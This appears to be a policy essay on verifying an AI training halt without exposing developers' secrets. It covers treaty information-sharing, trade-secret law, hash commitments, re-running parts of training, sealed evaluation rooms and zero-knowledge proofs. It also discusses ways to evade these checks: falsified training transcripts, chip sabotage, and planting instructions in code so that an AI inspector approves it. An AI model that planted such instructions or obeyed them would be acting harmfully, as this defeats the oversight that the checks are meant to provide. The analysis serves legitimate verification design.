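The protocol failed for reasons besides secrecy. The United States also argued that it would be poor at catching cheats, and major powers had long considered a secret biological programme less dangerous to them than a nuclear one. Companies and states would have risked their secrets for little gain in security. Governments that believed AI posed a serious danger would probably accept more risk if declarations helped them catch violations.

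### Sharing information with the United States and China

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the verifying body to share information about declared runs with the two largest AI powers, the United States and China (Article IV). Article X extends this to everything the body receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Under that article, the body "does not filter or withhold information" from either country. The body must also protect commercial and state secrets, but it can't withhold them from those two countries.

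As a precedent for Article X, Scher and colleagues quote the sentence in the IAEA's model agreement that protects commercial and industrial secrets. The next sentence forbids the IAEA from giving what it learns to any state, apart from the narrow exceptions mentioned above, so nuclear practice is a precedent against unrestricted sharing.

The effect of the clause depends on what the body receives. The draft lets the body's staff read code and data at the training site or through a secure system, but inspectors may not take data away. If the body never gets a copy of the code, it cannot pass one on. But its staff would write reports, and a few sentences in a report could describe an important method. The body can also ask for checkpoints and the finished model, and Article X, read literally, would require it to send these to both countries. The American and Chinese governments could then each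 have a working copy of a medical model that a French company had trained under an exemption.

For methods, the clause would add less than it first appears to, because American and Chinese inspectors would already see the code when approving a run. It would mainly give their governments lasting records, which are easier to pass on and study than an inspector's memory.

Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the clause. They expect the United States and China to trust only conclusions they have reached themselves. If the body could hold information back, each country might suspect that the other had influenced what it withheld. A discrepancy in the number of chips at a site could be the first sign of a secret training run, and getting the body to withhold that discrepancy would be an obvious way to hide the run.

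Rivals have exchanged sensitive technical data before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange recordings of the signals their missiles transmitted during test flights. The recordings revealed a good deal about the missiles' performance but not how to build them, whereas training code is a set of instructions for making a model.

By the earlier calculation, if the body and the two governments each had a 5% chance a year of leaking the files to somebody else, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14% a year. But the main problem for an American developer worried about China, or a Chinese developer worried about the United States, is that the rival government would receive the information even if nobody leaked it.

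The clause would be especially unattractive to other countries. A British or Japanese developer's information would go to the United States and China, while the developer's own government would have no equivalent right to information about American and Chinese runs. The draft allows more countries to join the Executive Council, but the sharing clause names only those two.

A strict whitelist would make sharing code less harmful. If it contained only published methods, an approved run couldn't lawfully use an unpublished one, and the code would contain few secrets beyond the developer's engineering. But if a developer could get an unpublished method approved, the list would have to describe it, and other developers need to read the list to know what they may use. Unless the body kept that entry confidential, the developer would have to choose between keeping the method secret and using it.

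The treaty could separate evidence of compliance from the methods. Both countries would get unfiltered chip counts, compute totals, monitoring alerts and the results of each whitelist check. For methods, the body could follow a rule that Scher and colleagues mention elsewhere in their draft, under which intelligence agencies don't pass on shared information without the supplier's permission. If either country doubted a whitelist check, its inspectors could re-examine the code on site. The two governments might reject this arrangement because it would give them less independent evidence than Article X does, but it would make the treaty much easier for developers and other states to accept.

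### Legal duties to keep secrets

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must request only the data they strictly need, have adequate cybersecurity, and delete the data once they no longer need it. They can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. As in the invented example, these rules limit how much the authorities hold and for how long, but they can't stop a determined thief.

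In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their jobs. A later law can provide that authority, but the Constitution still requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property.

The Supreme Court considered how this applies to secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit safety data. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. The law let the agency use one company's data when considering a competitor's application, and publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that the law took its property.

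The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, but its decision depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no right to expect it.
- From then until the end of September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed their protection. Using or revealing that data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking that required compensation.
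- From October 1978, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto could accept those terms in return for registration or keep its data to itself, so there was no taking.

An exempted training run resembles a pesticide registration, because the developer would submit information in return for permission to do something otherwise illegal. If the law stated from the start that American and Chinese officials would see the code, a developer would find it hard to claim that the government had broken a promise. The claim would be much stronger if the law guaranteed confidentiality and the government later shared the code, though compensation wouldn't make the method secret again.

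The law limits what a government can demand as a condition of permission. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list their ingredients by brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. The lead opinion rejected the idea that permission to sell cigarettes was a benefit comparable to a pesticide registration. An AI developer could make an argument like the tobacco companies' about permission to train a model, although a government acting to prevent a catastrophe would have a stronger case than Massachusetts did.

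### xAI's suit against California

California's AB 2013 is a test of how far a state can make AI developers reveal their methods publicly. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to publish documentation about their training data. It must include a high-level summary of the datasets covering at least twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets. But the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

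Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's law on disclosing AI training data. It argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claimed that the law took its property, compelled it to speak and denied it due process. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that, in its request for an order blocking enforcement, xAI said the law would give competitors a "roadmap" to its training.

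Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on 4 March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. He criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He still found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

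xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI reports. The appeal concerns only whether California may enforce the law against xAI while the case continues, so even a ruling for California wouldn't end the lawsuit.

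A confidential declaration should be easier to defend than AB 2013 against the property claim, because a company keeps most of a secret's value if only officials see it. Confidentiality helps less against the compelled-speech claim, because the ruling Perault cites covered even reports made only to the government. A victory for California would offer limited support for demanding all the training code, which is far more intrusive than requiring a general summary of training data.

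*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, which campaigns for the law, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are working to comply. This suggests that the companies can write summaries general enough to avoid revealing much valuable information, though such summaries may also tell the public little.

Judge Bernal's criticism of xAI suggests that a developer wanting extra protection should identify the particular method it considers secret and explain how disclosure would help a rival, instead of marking the whole file as confidential. The verifying body could then apply its strictest controls to a few items, and developers would have a clear record of what the body had promised to protect. The American pesticide law of 1972 had a similar system for marking data.

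## How methods can be checked without being handed over

A verifying body can check whether a training run follows the rules while the code and data stay with the developer, so it has no copy to leak. The methods range from having an inspector read the material on a screen to using mathematical proofs that confirm a fact about a calculation without revealing the calculation.

Suppose a halt is in force and a company has permission to train a medical model on two conditions. The model must pass each token through its layers only once, and no reward may depend on its written reasoning. The company also has a secret way of choosing its training data, which breaks no rule. An ideal check would confirm that the company meets both conditions without revealing how it chooses its data.

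### Reading the code on site

The simplest check is to send someone who understands the code to inspect it on site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on such visits by the treaty body's staff. No data leaves the site, the staff's access is logged, and there are safeguards against copying. If the developer shows the staff too little, the body can refuse to approve the training run. At sites that matter for national security, the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated checks.

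An inspector can learn more about methods by reading the code than through any other check. For the medical model, an inspector could find the setting for the number of passes, trace everything the reward program receives, and ask an engineer about anything unclear. This needs no new technology, but the inspector has to trust that the code they are shown is the code the chips run, and the developer has to trust the inspector.

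An inspector could remember things such as how the company selects data, and no log or search at the door can remove that memory. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that people notice much of what is around them and can recall it later, whereas both sides can inspect computer code in advance and design it to keep and transmit only the agreed result. Harack and colleagues similarly wrote that human evaluators of AI-enabled weapons would certainly learn things they didn't need for judging compliance.

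The company could redact the part of the program that selects data. The inspector would then have to take the company's word that this part contains nothing forbidden, such as an unapproved teacher model that writes the training text.

Evaluators who work inside a company see more than inspectors who visit. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could notice a change to the reward program soon after an engineer makes it, while a single inspection before the training run would miss it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a similar arrangement, with two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear plant, as Scher and colleagues note.

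However, embedding evaluators at a company makes the problem of memory worse, because someone who spends months there will hear about methods that have nothing to do with the rules. A company that has only pledged to give evaluators access can also narrow that access later.

### Fingerprints of records

A commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a record now and reveal them later, if at all. The developer runs the record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit of the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The developer sends the string to the verifying body before training and keeps the record. If an inspector later asks for the record, the developer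 hands it over and the inspector checks that it gives the string sent before training.

This simple version doesn't keep a short record secret. Suppose the record is only a parameter count between 10⁹ and 10¹³, given to three significant figures. There are 900 such values for each of the four factors of ten, so there are about 3,600 possible records. Anyone who has the string can compute the strings for all 3,600 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

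To prevent guessing, the developer can add a long random number to the record before computing the string. With a random number of 256 binary digits, each possible parameter count could produce any of about 10⁷⁷ strings, far too many to try. The developer keeps the random number and later hands it over with the record. Each entry in a declaration needs its own random number, because if two entries shared one, an inspector who received it with the first could guess the second.

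A developer can also combine many commitments into one by using a Merkle tree. The developer computes a string for each entry, joins the strings in pairs, computes a new string for each pair, and repeats the process until one string is left. Harack and colleagues suggest using this structure to commit to the records of many military devices without revealing how many there are. To open one entry out of 1,024, the developer shows that entry, its random number and ten other strings. The medical company could therefore commit to its whole configuration and later reveal the number of passes without revealing anything about its data.

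Developers could do all of this today with standard cryptography. A thief who broke into the verifying body would find only strings, which removes most of the danger of keeping many developers' records in one place. The developer must preserve the records, and the rules should treat a missing record as a failed check. Otherwise, a company could avoid failing by deleting its files.

A commitment doesn't show that the record is true. The company could commit to a program with one pass and then run a program with four. The commitment makes the company settle on its account before it knows what inspectors will ask, but inspectors still need evidence linking the record to what the chips did.

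### Re-running parts of the training

Inspectors can get that evidence by repeating some of the computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and influential scheme of this kind:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it. The moments have to be random, or a developer could swap in false parameters just before each one.
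2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the settings, the data in the order used, and complete copies of the model at intervals. It gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each stored hash, the developer has to identify the transcript that explains it.
4. In a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, programs repeat selected stretches of the training, from one saved copy of the model to the next, and check that the result is close to the recorded one.

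If the medical company had declared one pass and used four, repeating the stretch of training would produce different parameters. The same cluster could then test the transcript against the rules and report only whether it complies. Shavit writes that such a check could establish, among other things, the total compute, properties of the training data, the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, and the model's test scores.

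The main weakness is that a developer might construct a false transcript that passes. Hardware noise makes two honest repetitions of the same training differ slightly, so inspectors have to accept results that are close but not identical, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Researchers had already defeated an earlier version of the check. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their settings and data before training, when they can't yet know what the parameters will be at the random moments. But he saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the data depend on what the model does during training. That gap matters more now that training a model such as Beam can use more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

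He also suggests requiring every run to start from parameters that a known random number generator produces from a short declared seed. This would stop a developer from presenting the last part of a long run as a short new one. An exempted run that builds on an existing model can't meet this requirement, so the verifying body would also need the earlier model's transcript.

Inspecting chips could take hundreds or thousands of inspectors, depending on the compute limit being enforced. Shavit estimated that about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run well above 10²⁵ FLOP, anywhere in the world, within a month of its end. He assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide and that each inspector could do 1,000 inspections a year. That would take about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is ten times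 lower, so it would require ten times as many inspectors, or about 2,300.

#### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation if the others failed. For the medical model, the layers would work as follows.

| Layer | Evidence it uses | What it could show about the medical model |
|---|---|---|
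| Security features in AI chips | Logs that chips keep of their own activity | Which program ran, including the number of passes |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | Whether the traffic fits the declared program |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, plus re-running of samples | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | That someone let the reward program read the reasoning |
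| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | The same, if the people involved can't keep their story straight |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | A hidden run, or private discussion of a forbidden method |

Re-running a sample of the declared work may show that the work is genuine, but it can't show whether the chips did other work as well. The sensors help check for this by measuring how much power the site used. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of that power, little was left for a second, secret run.

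States could set up the three layers that depend on people with relatively little preparation, and these can expose a method without access to the code, but only if somebody talks or makes a mistake. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the other three layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. One problem they list as unsolved is detecting code and data that a developer has designed to fool partial re-running, which Shavit had also left unsolved two years earlier.

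#### A sealed room in the developer's data centre

Cankaya proposes a more detailed system for two states that don't trust each other's chips. It separates the collection of evidence from its examination.

A network tap on the cables of a group of servers copies the data going in and out, computes hashes of it, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The tap has no reprogrammable software. A glass splitter gives the developer an identical copy of the tap's output, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The developer keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each part was for.

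Later, inspectors pick hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching records into a sealed evaluation room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each computer repeats the work and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and both sides see it. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the list of hashes that passed. The developer's confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

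Repeating a large calculation requires fast AI chips, which both sides may distrust. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer sends the task to the fast chip but withholds the answer the developer claimed, so a compromised chip can't simply return that answer.

This system could check both conditions on the medical model without revealing the secret data selection to any person, because only the computers in the room would have access to it. Inspectors could also re-examine old records with better software, if the developer still has them, so anyone cheating would have to guess what future software might find.

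Cankaya presents the system as a working draft, and important parts of it don't exist yet. It is harder to build for an exempted run, because that is a training run. A tap around a few hundred chips is enough to monitor a model in use, but monitoring training requires either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster connections between chips. Two computers can also get slightly different results from the same calculation because they add rounded numbers in a different order. To reproduce a result exactly, the developer has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work, and how many requests the chips processed together.

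Even a good system will produce false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software, so the two states would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. A malicious computer in the room could leak information by failing on purpose, because each failure gives the inspectors one bit, a yes or a no. Cankaya would therefore treat failures as suspicious once they exceed a set limit.

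Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could provide politically workable verification for a few key data centres in about a year. They estimate that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. A halt that exempted only a few training runs might be able to start with the smaller programme if it confined those runs to a few sites.

### What a random sample can show

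Inspectors don't have to repeat a whole run. If a fraction p of the records breaks a rule and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records contain a violation, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so monitoring a larger data centre to the same standard takes no more checks. Cankaya gives the figures for several sample sizes.

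| Random checks | Chance of finding a 1% violation | Chance of finding a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

These figures hold only if every check of a violating record detects the violation. If checks miss half of them, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of finding a violation affecting 1% of records, and inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%. The developer must also be unable to predict or influence which records are chosen, so it has to hand over the hashes first. Sampling covers only the records in the pool, so it can't find undeclared chips.

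For training methods, the most questionable assumption is that a violation affects a steady share of the records. If the medical company's reward program reads the model's reasoning throughout reinforcement learning, nearly any check of that phase will reveal it. But some violations happen only once. DeepSeek's V3 went through about 235,000 pre-training steps, so 300 random checks would have about a 1 in 780 chance of including a particular step. Altering one step would normally make little difference, but a developer could use it to replace the model's parameters with those of a stronger, forbidden model. Inspectors should therefore also compare all the saved copies of the model and repeat any stretch of training where the parameters changed unusually fast.

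### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed room. The developer produces a proof that a particular calculation on its private data gives a particular result. Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals nothing about the data beyond what the result implies. For example, a developer could keep a model's parameters secret but still prove that the model produced a certain answer using the parameters the developer had committed to.

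Cankaya explains that most current systems hide a model's parameters but require its architecture to be public, including the number of layers, because the architecture determines the structure of the proof. The medical company could accept this, since its secret concerns data, but a company with an unpublished architecture could not. One team has hidden the architecture too, revealing only the model's approximate scale, though it did so for convolutional networks, a different design best known for its use on images.

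Producing a proof also takes much longer than running the model. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At full speed, the chip could run the same pass in about 0.17 seconds, so the proof takes nearly 5,000 times as long.

Sampling makes this practical for checking how a company uses a finished model. Cankaya estimates that an operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

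Zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to produce for training. One of V3's training steps processed about 63 million tokens, or some 31,000 passages of 2,048 tokens. Even if each proof took no longer for V3 than for the smaller model, proving only the predictions in one step, without the corrections to the parameters, would take one A100 more than nine months. The step itself took 2,048 chips about 20 seconds. Proving 300 steps would take 2,048 A100s six weeks, while V3's whole pre-training took less than eight. Checking smaller pieces of each step would take less computation, but zero-knowledge proofs of complete training runs are not yet feasible.

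Even with cheaper computing, a proof would show that a calculation gives a certain result, but not that the company's chips did that calculation and nothing else. Inspectors would still need network taps, or something similar, to connect the proof with the real run. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan in case the technology matures.

### Secure chips

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, support confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts the data and uses a secret key built into the hardware to sign a statement of which program it ran. A regulator and a developer could agree on a checking program, run it on the developer's private files, and rely on the signed result. For the medical model, the program could read the training code and report only that it found one pass and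 no access to the written reasoning.

This is the most practical of the automated checks. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks regulators could use the approach at scale today. It can also protect the inspectors' secrets, which matters because a developer that knows exactly what a test looks for can train the model to pass it while defeating its purpose.

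Confidential computing requires both sides to trust the chip instead of an inspector. That may be acceptable between a European regulator and an American company that both rely on Nvidia, but much less so between the United States and China. Either government might suspect that the other had persuaded or forced a chipmaker to build in a weakness, and the chip's owner has unlimited time to attack it in private. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but not for secrets that a major power would work hard to steal.

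Inspecting the chip doesn't solve the problem. According to Cankaya, researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the tiny quantities of other elements it adds to the silicon, leaving the visible layout unchanged. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices, whereas an AI chip has billions of components.

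Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a state secretly trying to cheat, though weaker versions could be available in months. Until then, they want inspectors on site. Harack instead proposes that the developer's chips produce commitments during the run and that the records be examined later in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Two rival states could probably secure one small building more easily than every chip in every data centre. But unlike Cankaya's design, this could require records to leave the developer's premises.

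### Recognising a new method

The conditions on the medical model suit an automatic check because they can be written exactly in code. The draft treaty's technique whitelist is much harder to check, because inspectors would have to recognise any method that isn't on it.

Cankaya notes that checking whether a whole model is on an approved list is a mechanical comparison, but deciding whether a new model belongs on the list takes judgement. The same is true of methods. Engineers can write one method in many ways, and no general procedure can decide whether any two programs always do the same thing. A new method can also consist entirely of familiar parts, as a looped transformer does. A human expert copes with this by working out what the code is for, and learns the method in the process.

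#### Approving exact programs

The verifying body could avoid having to decide whether a run's code is new or just unusual by approving exact programs instead of ideas. It would publish a library of training code, and exempted runs could use only that code. A check inside the sealed room would compare hashes of the run's code with those of the library, and any code outside the library would fail.

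This would work for developers willing to use standard tools, who may include most developers of medical or safety models. But engineers routinely adapt their code to their chips, so requiring an exact match would block many harmless runs. A developer can also introduce a new method by changing the data or settings without changing the program. The medical company's data selection is an example, and the draft treaty's definition of a method includes data selection. An expert would also have to read each program before it joins the library. Reading each method once is an improvement on reading it in every run, but a developer with a secret method would still have to show it to that expert.

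#### An inspector that forgets

A more promising answer is to put an AI model in the sealed room. The model could read all the code, compare it with an archive of published methods, and report whether anything looks new. Ideally, it would understand the code as well as an expert but remember none of it after the operators wiped its memory. Cankaya describes a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. The original system relies on secure chips, but Cankaya thinks its software could run in his evaluation room.

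Short answers limit how much information leaks but don't eliminate the leak. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so 1,000 questions could reveal up to 2,000 bits, enough for about 250 characters of ordinary text. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance on a small number of questions and their exact wording.

The developer might also hide instructions in its code that tell the AI inspector to approve it. And each state would worry that the other had trained the inspector to overlook certain methods. The usual solution in a sealed room is for each side to bring its own system and release a result only when the two systems agree. That works for arithmetic, because computers that haven't been tampered with can get identical answers, but two AI models may well disagree about whether a method is new even if neither has been tampered with, as two human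 experts might.

Even a good AI inspector would often raise false alarms. Suppose a training program uses 200 techniques, all of them approved, and the inspector wrongly flags 1% of approved techniques as new. It would raise an average of two false alarms per run, and about 87% of such runs would have at least one. The verifying body would need somebody to look at the code before treating an alarm as proof of a new technique.

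An AI inspector is therefore better at narrowing the search than at making the decision. A human expert might have to read two techniques instead of 200, and the medical company's data selection might not be among them. When the inspector flags a technique, the developer could either replace it with an approved one and run the check again, or show it to a human and argue that it should be allowed.

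That choice can keep unapproved methods out of the run without anyone learning the developer's secret, but it wouldn't uncover forbidden research, because a guilty developer would withdraw the method. If the verifying body also wants to discover such research, an expert would have to read the flagged code and ask where it came from. The expert could do this inside the sealed room and see only that code, but would still remember it afterwards.
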